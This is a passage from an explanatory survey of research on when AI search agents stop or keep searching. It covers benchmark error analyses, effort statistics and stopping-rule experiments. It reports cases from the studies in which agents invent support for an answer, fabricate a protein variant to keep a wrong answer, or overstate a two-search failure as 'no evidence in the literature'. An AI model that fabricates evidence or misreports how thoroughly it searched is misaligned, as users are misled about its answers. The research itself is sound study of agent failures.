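| GPT-4.1 Nano | 19.5 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 28.6 |

But people correctly answered 54 questions that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong, and Gemini correctly answered 53 that people got wrong. On the other 393 questions, or 79 per cent, both were right or both were wrong. Two unrelated sets of results with this accuracy would match about 71 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24. Pairs of models with similar accuracy reached about 0.43.

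Borchmann and colleagues conclude that people and agents have different abilities, and that a team of both could beat either. Both got only 33 of the 500 questions wrong, so a team could do better if someone could tell which of two conflicting answers to trust. But the low agreement between people and agents may partly reflect ordinary slips. Someone who misses a word on one question might not miss it on the next, and the study does not report how often two people would agree with each other.

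Many of the human errors look like slips. One person, asked which trousers a dress code forbids, listed the permitted ones. Another reported the second-largest penalty in a legal case instead of the largest. Comprehension failures made up 64 per cent of the errors on questions that only Gemini got right. These failures almost disappeared when people received the correct pages, so people could clearly read the documents. Searching may have taken up attention they needed for reading, and in cases like the sodium question the search had missed some of the evidence.

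People needed fewer searches than agents, answering about 50 per cent of the questions correctly with a single query, compared with about 12 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Snowflake, the data company where Borchmann works, summarised the study in *Accuracy at What Cost?* (2026), which concludes that agents work roughly five times as hard as people. That figure exaggerates the typical difference because it compares the one or two rounds people typically needed with the agents' maximum of nine.

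Gemini's first queries were not much worse than people's, finding the right document about 70 per cent of the time, against about 80 per cent. So in most runs, Gemini had a page of the right document after one search but kept searching. Sometimes it may have been checking an answer it already had. In other cases it probably had the wrong page of that document and could only reach another by searching again.

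Borchmann and colleagues write that people and agents worked under identical constraints, but the people's search program included a viewer in which they could leaf through a whole PDF. The accuracy figures are consistent with the viewer giving people an advantage. People led Gemini by 13 points on questions about several pages of one document, where leafing through helps most, and were a point behind when the evidence was in several documents. DeepRead's agent got the same advantage from being able to read a section.

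Agents fall further behind people in other settings. In *MERRIN* (2026), five undergraduates answered a sample of 50 questions about text, images and video on the web. They got 71.4 per cent right, while the better of two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro got 40.1 per cent. Taking longer also helped the students more than it helped the agents. *SciExplore* (2026), which covers searches of scientific databases, reports that experts typically narrow a search with filters and exact names, whereas agents often guess an answer and then search to check it.

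### Effort and accuracy: the Kuiper statistic

An agent that gets the answer wrong after nine searches has wasted more effort than one that gets it wrong after a single search. Borchmann and colleagues use the Kuiper statistic to measure how accuracy varies with effort, which they usually count in tool calls.

First, sort the *N* questions from least to most effort. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 if the answer to the *j*th question in this order is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *ȳ* be the average accuracy. Then keep a running total of how far the results are above or below average:

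*D*₀ = 0  *D*ₖ = Σ (*y*ⱼ − *ȳ*), summed over *j* = 1 to *k*

The Kuiper statistic *K* is the highest value of *D* minus the lowest. In an example with six questions, the efforts are 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, and the agent gets the fourth and sixth wrong. Its average accuracy is 4/6, so each right answer adds 1/3 to the total and each wrong one subtracts 2/3.

| Effort | Result | Change | Running total |
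| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | right | +1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | right | +1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | wrong | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| 7 | right | +1/3 | 2/3 |
| 9 | wrong | −2/3 | 0 |

The total peaks at 1 and never falls below 0, so *K* = 1.0. The right answers are concentrated at low effort, which pushes the total up at the start.

On the 500 test questions, people had a *K* of 14.6 and the agents ranged from 22.9 to 73.2. Snowflake takes the low human value as a sign that people invest effort rationally. But some of *K* is noise, because with 500 questions and 82 per cent accuracy, putting the right and wrong answers in random order would give a *K* of about 10 on average. People's accuracy therefore depended only slightly on how many searches they made, much less than agents' accuracy did.

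A low *K* doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because an agent that is usually wrong whether it searches once or nine times can also have one. GPT-4.1 Nano answered only 19.5 per cent of the questions correctly, but its *K* of 28.6 is close to Gemini 3 Pro's and far better than GPT-5's 52.6. Borchmann and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading *K* together with accuracy.

A high *K* can also come from sensible behaviour, because the formula doesn't depend on whether accuracy falls or rises with effort. If the results in the example are reversed, so that the agent gets the first and third questions wrong and the rest right, the running total drops to −1 before returning to 0, and *K* is again 1.0. But this second agent gives up quickly on the questions it can't answer, and all its long searches end in right answers.

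Even when accuracy falls with effort, the agent may not be at fault, because the questions that took the most searching may have been the hardest, as with DeepRead's failed runs. People were also less accurate when they took longer, getting 86 per cent right when they answered within a minute and 68 per cent when they took more than ten. Testing whether an agent should have stopped sooner would require stopping it earlier and comparing the results, as experiments on stopping rules do.

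Comparing effort between agents is harder still, because many searches may indicate either thoroughness or difficulty finding the right documents. In *CMASS* (2026), two small models made more tool calls than GPT-6.1 Sol on one set of questions but scored 27.5 and 16.3 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. In SciExplore, however, the systems that searched more were more accurate.

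Some of the extra effort in MADQA was clearly wasted. Borchmann and colleagues tried a design called a recursive language model, which writes code to split up the whole collection and calls further models to process the pieces. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it used over 270 million tokens, cost about $850 and reached 70.5 per cent accuracy. The ordinary search agent with the same model reached 80.6 per cent for about $45. With Gemini 3 Pro, the recursive design had the lowest *K* of any agent, 22.9, but was 8 points less accurate than the search agent.

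### Limits and newer scores

The limit on search steps affects which agent performs best. Gemini 3 Pro leads when agents can use all their allowed steps, but with three steps or fewer it does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A different limit would probably change the mix of errors too, since an agent that runs out of searches early has less chance to recover from a bad first query.

The documents are all public and in English, and most are American. Models could guess between 9 and 15 per cent of the answers without seeing any of the documents. None of the documents contains instructions planted to derail an agent or pages laid out to deceive one, so a high score is no evidence that an agent would cope with either.

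OxRML's *MADQA*, the public release of the data, withholds the answers and evidence pages for the 500 test questions. This makes it harder to train a model on them, but it also means outsiders can repeat the sorting of errors only on the other 1,750 questions.

Later results suggest that the keyword search was much of the reason for the 82 per cent ceiling. Mixedbread, a company that sells document search, reports in *Closing the Oracle Gap for Your Agents* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.2 per cent with one search using Mixedbread's engine. The same model had scored 78.6 per cent with one search using Google's, and 82.2 per cent with up to nine keyword searches. Button, an agent from the company Distyl AI that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mixedbread's engine, scored 91.7 per cent. In May 2026, Mixedbread tested Gemini 3.5 Flash with a version of its engine that searches repeatedly, and got 93.4 per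 cent.

An accuracy of 93.4 per cent leaves only about 33 wrong answers on the test set, and Mixedbread doesn't break them down by cause. With better search, a larger share of them may be comprehension failures. But the 35.7 per cent of errors attributed to wrong documents came from agents using keyword search, so that figure can't be applied to these newer systems.

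## Answering before the evidence is in: traces of two web search agents

Borchmann and colleagues sorted errors by the pages an agent cited, but citations don't show whether the agent stopped too soon. Yu and colleagues looked for early stopping in the agents' traces. For a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, they ran two models on the same web search tasks and had GPT-5 label what went wrong in each run. GPT-5-mini often answered before it had the evidence. MiroThinker-30B rarely did, but it overlooked far more of what it found.

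### Two models and five kinds of error

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model for research tasks. They used version 1.5 of MiroThinker, a successor to the version 1.0 of November 2025. Both models ran in the same harness. The main text describes two tools, a search tool that returned results and summaries and a fetch tool that returned the text of a page. The appendix also lists tools for Wikipedia, archived pages and files, so the agents may have had more than two.

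Yu and colleagues drew the tasks from four benchmarks. They took 100 questions each from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, whose answers are facts that are hard to find on the web. They added 103 text-only questions from GAIA, which take several steps to answer, and 100 from XBench-DS, a Chinese benchmark that requires repeated searches.

The researchers identified five types of error by reading a sample of traces, and GPT-5 then assigned the labels. The table totals these labels across all four benchmarks.

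| Label | What the agent did | GPT-5-mini | MiroThinker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature stopping | Answered before collecting all the necessary evidence | 174 | 18 |
| Ineffective query | Sent vague or badly aimed searches, or repeated ones that had failed | 67 | 79 |
| Surface-level skimming | Relied on search snippets instead of opening the pages | 38 | 34 |
| Observation neglect | Retrieved relevant information but didn't use it | 6 | 50 |
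| Rabbit hole trap | Spent several steps in a row on barely relevant pages | 5 | 26 |
| No error | | 113 | 198 |

GPT-5-mini's labels add up to 403, one per task. MiroThinker's add up to 405, because its columns for BrowseComp and BrowseComp-zh come to 106 and 96 instead of 100 each. Yu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which is too small to affect the comparison.

Premature stopping accounts for 60 per cent of GPT-5-mini's errors and 9 per cent of MiroThinker's. The gap appears on every benchmark and is widest on XBench-DS, which is also where GPT-5-mini falls furthest behind in accuracy.

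| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | GAIA | XBench-DS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature stops, GPT-5-mini | 20 | 38 | 41 | 75 |
| Premature stops, MiroThinker | 4 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Error-free, GPT-5-mini | 14.0% | 27.0% | 51.5% | 19.0% |
| Correct, GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 29.0% | 56.3% | 41.0% |
| Error-free, MiroThinker | 17.0% | 45.0% | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Correct, MiroThinker | 17.0% | 42.0% | 63.1% | 73.0% |

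Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini tends to stop exploring early, while MiroThinker persists but writes poor queries and misses evidence. MiroThinker did keep going, with averages of 42 to 62 steps per task across the four benchmarks. Yu and colleagues don't report step counts for GPT-5-mini, so it is unclear how early it stopped.

The two models have similar numbers of poor queries, though, with 79 for MiroThinker and 67 for GPT-5-mini. Nearly all of these are on the two BrowseComp sets, where the facts are hardest to find. The models differ more in neglected observations and detours, with 76 for MiroThinker and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Part of that difference may come from MiroThinker's persistence, because an agent that stops after a few searches has had less chance to overlook something or get lost.

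### Why the remedies differ

GPT-5-mini might do better if the harness made it check its evidence before answering or keep searching. Neither change is likely to help MiroThinker much when it has already taken 50 steps. With more steps, it could overlook more results and, if its queries are bad, run more bad queries. It needs help wording searches and keeping track of what it has found.

Two agents with almost the same score can need different remedies. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (August 2026) compared six open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus, using human judgements of which documents contain enough to derive the answer. Kimi K2.6 answered 69.2 per cent of questions correctly and DeepSeek V4 Pro 68.6 per cent. In 52 per cent of its failures, Kimi had already retrieved at least one document with enough to derive the answer, so better searching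 would not have been enough. DeepSeek had retrieved one in under half of its failures.

In that comparison, failed runs were longer than successful ones. When agents found evidence, they usually found it early, and the failed runs then kept searching but found little more. Stopping too early is therefore a serious problem for GPT-5-mini but not for search agents in general, and making every agent search longer would waste effort for many of the others.

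### Relying on snippets

The two models relied on snippets about equally often. Yu and colleagues describe agents that reword the query or stop when they don't find a fact in the snippets, instead of opening a page.

MiroThinker sometimes meant to open a page but failed to. In one trace it wrote "Open the page" in its reasoning, but then put the page's address into the search tool, which returned search results instead. Yu and colleagues call this a tool-function mismatch and note that putting addresses in the search box was a common form. Mismatches of all forms made up 434 of MiroThinker's 4,666 steps on BrowseComp. In another 392 steps, the website blocked the agent.

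Other agents open few pages too. The six models in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* made a median of 14 to 33 searches per question but opened a median of one to three documents. Their snippets ran to 512 tokens, much longer than web search snippets usually are, so an agent could often get what it needed without opening a document.

An agent may open a page without using all of it. In an example from *SciExplore* (July 2026), an agent had to tabulate studies of electrical brain stimulation, including the number of participants. It opened the right paper and entered 20, the number in the abstract. According to a later passage in the paper, only 18 people finished the experiment.

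### How far to trust the labels

In seven of the eight pairings of model and benchmark, the share of error-free traces is within five percentage points of accuracy. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that their error categories are valid. But GPT-5 received the correct answer along with each trace, and the printed instructions define success as retrieving everything needed to match that answer. A model that can compare a trace's answer with the correct one will tend to find an error when the two differ. The two rates could therefore be close even if GPT-5 often picked the wrong one of the five errors.

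XBench-DS is the exception. GPT-5-mini answered 41 of the 100 questions correctly, but GPT-5 labelled only 19 of its traces error-free, so at least 22 correct answers came from traces with an error. All but six of the errors on this benchmark were premature stops, so at least 16 of the 75 premature stops must have ended in a correct answer.

GPT-5-mini may have known some of those answers already. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that agents can answer up to 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp questions without tools, and that more than half of their search queries start from the model's guesses instead of leads in the results. Running GPT-5-mini on XBench-DS without tools would show how much it knew, but Yu and colleagues don't report such a test. The label can still be fair when the answer is right, because a user can't tell a remembered answer from a wrong guess if the agent hasn't found the evidence.

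The printed instructions also can't be the ones that produced the results, so GPT-5 presumably worked from another version. The printed version gives the judge four errors to choose from, including "information missing", which doesn't appear in the results. It leaves out observation neglect and surface-level skimming, which together account for 128 labels.

The categories also overlap. In the one search trace that Yu and colleagues print as an example of a task-level error, the agent had to identify something connected with a band and a music video. It sent broad queries about bands with "Saint" in their name and about national tragedies, opened no pages, and reported that it had failed. GPT-5, the judge, labeled the error "ineffective query", but it was also a case of premature stopping, since the agent gave up without the evidence. GPT-5 ruled out skimming because the transcript contained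 no snippets. Web searches nearly always return snippets, so the cleaned-up transcript may have left them out, in which case GPT-5 could not tell what the agent had ignored.

Yu and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with GPT-5's labels. The difference in premature stopping is probably real, because 174 against 18 is a large gap and random mislabelling would have affected both models. The exact counts are less reliable, particularly for errors that are easy to confuse.

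### What counts as enough evidence?

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, did check their judge against people. Their evaluation, SeekBench, gives the results of each search two marks. Clarity *C* is 1 if the results are unambiguous, and sufficiency *Q* is 1 if they contain enough information to answer the query. The evidence state is

*E* = *C* + *Q*

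and only *E* = 2 counts as good evidence. An agent is overconfident if it gives a final answer although none of its searches reached 2.

GPT-4.1-mini assigned these and other marks in 28,493 traces from seven question sets. Its agreement with human experts was 0.73 on Cohen's κ, compared with 0.81 among the experts. Shao and colleagues removed questions that agents could answer without searching, so remembered answers are less of a problem than on XBench-DS.

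All the agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Without further training, it answered overconfidently in 63.1 per cent of traces, and in 51.1 per cent when its prompt included worked examples. Four versions from 2025, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results), averaged 35.3 per cent:

| | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence but didn't answer |
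| --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |

Search-R1 was the most cautious, and it paid for this by leaving the most questions unanswered when it had the evidence.

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites SeekBench as showing that agents trained by reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5 per cent of traces. That figure comes from one sentence about the timing of answers in an appendix, with no calculation given. It conflicts with the 35.3 per cent that Shao and colleagues report for the same agents in the same study.

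The two figures may have different denominators. The 76.5 per cent may be the share of traces without good evidence that still ended in an answer. If 46 per cent of all traces never reached good evidence, the overconfident share of all traces would be close to the reported 35.3 per cent. This is a guess. The 35.3 per cent figure is safer to cite because it has a stated definition and a breakdown by agent.

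Even that figure depends on a weak test of sufficiency. The judge is told to check whether the results answer the search query, not the user's question. If an agent searches for Halden's 2022 revenue and gets the 2022 income statement, the judge would mark the evidence as good. The agent could then answer the question about growth in 2023 without opening the 2023 report, and SeekBench would not count it as overconfident. The test can also be too strict, because an agent might combine several incomplete results into a sound answer. The evidence marks still predict accuracy to some extent. The trained agents were right 31.6 per cent of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4 per cent when they had none.

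### Checking each condition

For questions with several conditions, researchers can instead check whether the agent considered every condition. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Is Enough Not Enough?* for 215 questions whose answers must each meet at least three independent conditions. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, went through the traces step by step and recorded, for every candidate answer and condition, whether the search results supported the condition and whether the agent had taken a view on it. A "premature exit" is a run that ends with at least one condition for which the agent has found no evidence and expressed no view.

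This happened in 33 per cent of runs with Tongyi DeepResearch, a search model from 2025. For simpler agents built on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, both from August 2025, the rates were 55 and 60 per cent. All three agents averaged more than 40 turns per question. So an agent can search for a long time and still never investigate one of the conditions, which makes the length of a run a poor guide to whether it ended too early.

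About 19 per cent of Tongyi DeepResearch's answers were correct even though at least one condition lacked support. GPT-5-mini's correct answers on XBench-DS showed a similar pattern. A human check found that the judge was right 93 per cent of the time about whether an answer had an unsupported condition, but the check didn't cover the finer label of premature exit.

### When a search finds nothing

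An agent can also stop early because it concludes that there is nothing to find. One SciExplore question asked which mutations in the RNLS gene have a strong statistical link to amyloid deposits in the brain, and how common they are among the Amish. The agent ran two similar searches, then replied that it could find no evidence of any such mutation in the literature or public databases. *SciExplore* calls this "premature abandonment". The agent could have looked up amyloid deposits in a catalogue of genetic studies and then checked the results for RNLS.

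Read literally, the reply means only that the search failed, but a reader would take "no evidence in the literature" to mean that someone had looked properly. Two searches can't support that, especially for a question from SciExplore, which includes only questions that its annotators could not solve within ten minutes.

Agents that don't give up may instead invent support for an answer. Another question described a paper on a "coupling method", published after 2015, with more than 50 references and five spectra in its sixth figure. The agent found a 2017 paper on a related topic and said it met every condition. To support the reference count, it wrote "typical for this journal and topic", so it evidently hadn't counted the references.

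In a third example, searching made the answer worse. The question gave a drug's chemical formula and its use against sore throats, and asked for the drug's target protein, which is 604 amino acids long. Without search, the model named the right protein. With search, it settled on a sodium channel associated with pain. The search results then showed that this protein has about 1,956 amino acids, and the model made up a 604-amino-acid version of it to keep its answer.

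The examples carry no model names, and there are no counts of how often each error occurred. The systems in the main test all date from 2024 and 2025:

- Language models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-72B, two Qwen3 models (30B and 235B), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also ran with search.
- Research agents: Tongyi DeepResearch, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research.

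GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than two searches per question and scored 21.6 per cent overall, against 46.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro with search. These results are consistent with the explanation that agents give up early, but the models differ in other ways too. Every SciExplore question has an answer, so concluding that nothing exists is always wrong on this benchmark, although it is sometimes right in ordinary use.

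### Early stopping in newer models

Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks where doing nothing could be correct. Each agent received a software project and either a code change or a reported gap in the documentation, and had to decide whether the documentation needed an update. No update was needed in 87 of the 292 cases. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, a newer group than in the studies above.

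Some of the agents that wrongly did nothing had searched the documentation for a feature, found no mention of it, and concluded that the project had left it out on purpose. But the missing page could be the gap they were supposed to fill. Liu and colleagues point out that the search comes back empty whether the omission was deliberate or an oversight.

They also examined the traces behind 1,267 submitted updates. In 33.1 per cent, the agent made a plausible assumption instead of looking at the decisive evidence. In 30.1 per cent, it stopped at the first page that seemed worth editing and missed others that needed the same change. Writing documentation is a different task from answering questions, so these rates don't apply directly to question answering. But here too, the causes of failure were not clearly related to the length of the trace. An agent could stop investigating early and then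 spend many steps polishing an incomplete draft.

*CAVEAT* (2026) found a more extreme case in simulated online shopping. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks, each time after stopping on the first of 88 pages of results. It bought a product that met the requirements, although a better one was listed further down. Few human shoppers would look through 88 pages either, and the shop was designed to steer agents towards worse choices. Agents often stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so these statements were little help in spotting the problem.

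## Deciding when to stop: experiments on stopping rules

An agent that stops at the first of 88 pages may stop too soon, and one that reads all 88 probably wastes its time. Where it should stop depends on what the next search is likely to bring. Write *h* for the chance that the search helps, *g* for the gain in accuracy if it does, *d* for the accuracy lost to distraction if it doesn't, and *c* for its cost, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. Another search is worth making if

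*hg* − (1 − *h*)*d* > *c*

Suppose a helpful search would raise the agent's chance of being right by 0.5, a useless one would lower it by 0.02, and a search is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 0.05 on average. If the next search has a 30 per cent chance of helping, the average improvement is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.136, so the agent should search. After several useless results, the chance of helping may be down to 10 per cent. The average improvement is then 0.032, which is below 0.05, so the agent should answer. For a multi-hop question, *g* has to include what the search makes possible later, because finding the first of two links may not improve the answer until the agent finds the second.

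No agent has these numbers, so designers use simpler rules. The simplest is a fixed step budget, which ignores what the agent has found. A confidence rule stops the search when the model's confidence in its answer seems high, for instance because repeated prompts produce the same answer. A separate check uses another program or model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Ji and colleagues report that budgets tuned on one question set transfer poorly to sets with a different number of links or distracting passages. They also find that confidence rules and checks are poorly calibrated on new kinds of data.

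### Searching for what the model already knows

Early studies of over-searching tested whether the model needed to search at all. In *Search Wisely* (May 2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested versions of R1-Searcher and Search-R1 built on a 7-billion-parameter model. For every search step, they asked the model to answer the same sub-question from memory and the preceding text. R1-Searcher could do this in 20.2 per cent of its search steps and Search-R1 in 27.7 per cent.

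The same models also searched too little. Of the steps they took without searching, R1-Searcher got 63 per cent wrong and Search-R1 got 34 per cent wrong. A "needless" search in this sense can still be useful, because it gives the user a source for a fact that the model would otherwise supply from its training. The measure is also of little use for a company's internal files, whose contents the model can't supply from training.

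Later that year, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, trained models with a reward for searching only when necessary and reported an over-search rate of 2.3 per cent. Much of the apparent drop from 27 per cent seems to come from a new test, which gave the model each search query without the preceding text. Under this test, models they trained without the new reward already scored between 3.8 and 8.4 per cent. The like-for-like improvement for their best model was from 5.2 to 2.3 per cent.

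They also tried penalising only one kind of mistake at a time in a model with 3 billion parameters. Penalising only needless searches raised the error rate in steps without a search from 47.5 to 52.7 per cent and lowered accuracy from 59.3 to 58.8 per cent. Penalising only missing searches raised accuracy to 63.3 per cent, and penalising both raised it to 64.1 per cent. So most of the gain in accuracy came from making the model search when it needed to.

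### Useless results and what agents do about them

Each useless result should lower an agent's estimate of *h*, and several in a row should lower it a lot. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents stop for this reason. It used multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence. The agent had eight actions, including its final answer.

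The program simulated a failing search tool by replacing results with paragraphs from other questions' collections. In the six conditions, search worked throughout; failed throughout; failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered; or worked twice and then failed. An agent that always gave up quickly would do badly when search recovered, but continuing to search would gain an agent nothing if the tool kept failing.

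The researchers also asked the agent whether each result was useful or useless. They asked in a copy of the conversation, which they then discarded, so neither the question nor the reply affected what the agent did next. For most runs without intervention, they collected these ratings afterwards by replaying the conversation.

When search was failing, every model with recorded ratings rated the results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But the models rarely stopped searching in response. After five such ratings in a row, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions, Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284. On the remaining questions, they almost always searched until the budget ran out.

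Zhang and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Llama-3.1-8B rated answering at once as the better choice at 595 decision points, but answered at only 32 of them. Expecting the next search to work therefore does not seem to explain why it usually continued at those points.

### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent that answers more often after five useless results than after one may be reacting to the results, or it may always answer late, since five results take longer to collect than one. In a simulation, an agent that decided when to answer based only on elapsed time scored as high as +0.5 on a comparison of this kind.

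Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories at the same step. Say an agent has received five results. In one history it rated all five useless. In the other it rated the second useful and the remaining four useless, so the current run of useless results is only three. They define

Δ = P(answer | all results useless) − P(answer | latest useless, an earlier one useful)

with both probabilities taken at the same step. An agent that always answers after the fifth result does so in both histories, so its Δ is 0. The same goes for an agent that waits for the deadline. An agent that answers after five useless results in a row stops in the first history and continues in the second, which makes its Δ positive.

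The published Δ values pool decisions made after three to six results. They exclude the last possible action because every agent has a reason to answer at that point. An agent that stops after exactly five useless results can't reach a pooled Δ of 1, because it continues in both histories after three or four results.

A negative Δ can be reasonable, because an agent that found something useful earlier has more to base an answer on and so may answer sooner. Zhang and colleagues fitted a second statistical model to separate this effect from the effect of a run of useless results. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the run had almost no effect, as each further useless rating lowered the chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

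### What prompts, budgets and prices changed

The basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not an obvious mistake. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of telling the agent more. The table gives the results for two models, with accuracy averaged over the six conditions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Δ | Qwen3-32B, accuracy | Δ |
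| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic prompt | 19.2% | −0.11 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| May answer from memory | 21.3% | −0.16 | 51.7% | +0.01 |
| Also told the budget | 32.8% | −0.18 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| Also told the budget and a price per search | 32.6% | −0.18 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| Told to stop after five useless results | 20.6% | −0.31 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| Shown its count of useless results | 36.0% | −0.24 | – | – |
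| Forced to answer after five useless results | 23.7% | +0.33 | 57.2% | +0.33 |
| Told the budget and forced | 37.5% | +0.21 | 57.8% | +0.19 |

Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop searching earlier, but often too early. When search failed three times and then recovered, the model answered 55 per cent of questions before seeing any real result.

Telling agents their budget raised accuracy a good deal, mostly because they then answered before they ran out of actions. When a source never worked, the three smaller models gave 51 to 79 per cent of their answers on the last action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved these answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made about twice as many searches but were no more accurate.

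Deducting 0.05 points per search, against 1 point for a right answer, didn't change this for the smaller models. With the same deduction, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever it had found, and scored about 5 points higher than when the harness forced it to stop. So telling a strong model about the deduction in one sentence may be enough if wrong guesses aren't penalized, although the model still isn't using the evidence to decide when to stop.

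Extended reasoning had a similar effect. With it, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions when search never worked, compared with 11 per cent without it. But the model also answered before getting any real result on 47 per cent of questions when search recovered after two failures. Only Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without help.

### Forcing an answer after five useless results

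Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents should have stopped sooner, which the Kuiper statistic can't show. After five useless ratings in a row, the harness removed the search tools, so the agent could only give its final answer. In the condition where search never worked, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and got 114 of them right. Across all six conditions, its accuracy rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent. The four open-weight models in the main comparison gained 2.6 to 6.4 points.

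Doubling the budget no longer delayed the answer, because the rule depends only on the ratings. The timing of the "useless" ratings also mattered. The three smaller models scored 1.1 to 2.9 points lower when the researchers replaced the ratings with random ones that were "useless" just as often. But a crude test of how many words the result shared with the question worked about as well as the agent's own ratings. The agents had lacked a harness that acted on the signal, and producing the signal could take little compute.

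When the rule forces an agent to answer, the answer comes largely from the model's memory, which limits how far the result applies. Models remember a lot of Wikipedia, and the experiment counted a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. An agent searching a company's archive usually can't fall back on memory, so if it finds nothing, it should report that the search failed.

The threshold of five failures also suited the experiment because a broken source recovered after at most three. In an additional test, search recovered after five failures, just after the rule had made the agent give up. In that test, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14.

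Irrelevant paragraphs are also easier to recognise than the results of most real search failures. Zhang and colleagues tried a harder version, in which search returned the right pages with the supporting facts removed. Agents rated 76 to 97 per cent of these results useless. Forcing agents to answer still helped, but telling them their budget helped more.

### Learning to stop for the wrong reason

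A model trained on examples of good stopping decisions may not learn what made them good. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient in *CaRT*. After each answer from the patient, a small model decided whether there was enough information for a diagnosis. After ordinary training on examples, the model stopped more often as the conversation grew longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said. They warn that a confident tone could mislead a model in the same way.

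They addressed this by training the model on pairs of nearly identical conversations. They took a conversation in which the last answer made a correct diagnosis much more likely, and replaced that last exchange with an uninformative one. The model learned to stop in the first version and continue in the second. Both versions have the same length, so the model couldn't use length to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues' same-step comparison uses a similar idea to measure agents.

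On 102 test conversations, the untrained model made the right decision 56.7 per cent of the time, and the model trained on pairs did so 84.9 per cent of the time. Adding written reasons to the training examples lowered the trained model's accuracy to 66.3 per cent, although Liu and colleagues found signs that the reasons helped it generalise. They tested the method on diagnosis and mathematics. An agent that searches documents could pick up on similar false cues, such as the number of pages it has opened, but it is untested whether the same training would help.

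### Checking every link: HALT

A separate check can look at the evidence as a whole or, as in *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026), at each part of the question. Before the search starts, HALT lists a claim for each link the answer needs. After every search, a small model compares the new sentences with each claim and labels the claim "match", "partial" or "null". The harness stops the search when every claim has a match.

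Suppose someone asks where to find the head office of the firm that audits the company that bought Halden's rental business. The answer depends on three facts: Corvane bought the business, Marsh Tolley audits Corvane, and Marsh Tolley's head office is in Bristol. The first search returns a press release about the sale. It names Corvane as the buyer and says that Halden's auditor, Pell Strand of Leeds, reviewed the terms.

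The press release is strong evidence for the first link, and it also mentions an auditor and a city. A model that judges the evidence as a whole could easily accept it and let the agent answer "Leeds". A check of each link should go like this:

| Source found | Buyer | Buyer's auditor | Auditor's city | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halden's press release | match | null | null | continue |
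| Corvane's annual report | match | match | null | continue |
| Marsh Tolley's website | match | match | match | answer "Bristol" |

The claims are hard to write before anyone knows the answer. At the start, the system can only refer to "the company that bought the rental business", because it hasn't yet found Corvane's name. Roh and Han therefore tested two versions. One took its claims from the benchmark's annotations, which identify the supporting sentences and wouldn't exist in real use. The other had a model write the claims from the question alone.

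The experiments used 1,000 questions from each of 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each question came with a small collection of relevant and distracting paragraphs. The agent, built on a 3-billion-parameter model, used its whole budget on 78 to 88 per cent of questions. Each cell below shows the change in the number of searches, then the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with letting the agent run on.

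| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HALT, annotated claims | −37%, +1.5 | −45%, −0.9 | −20%, +0.3 |
| HALT, generated claims | −17%, +0.3 | −18%, −0.1 | −2%, −0.1 |
| Check of the evidence as a whole | −13% | −28% | −10% |
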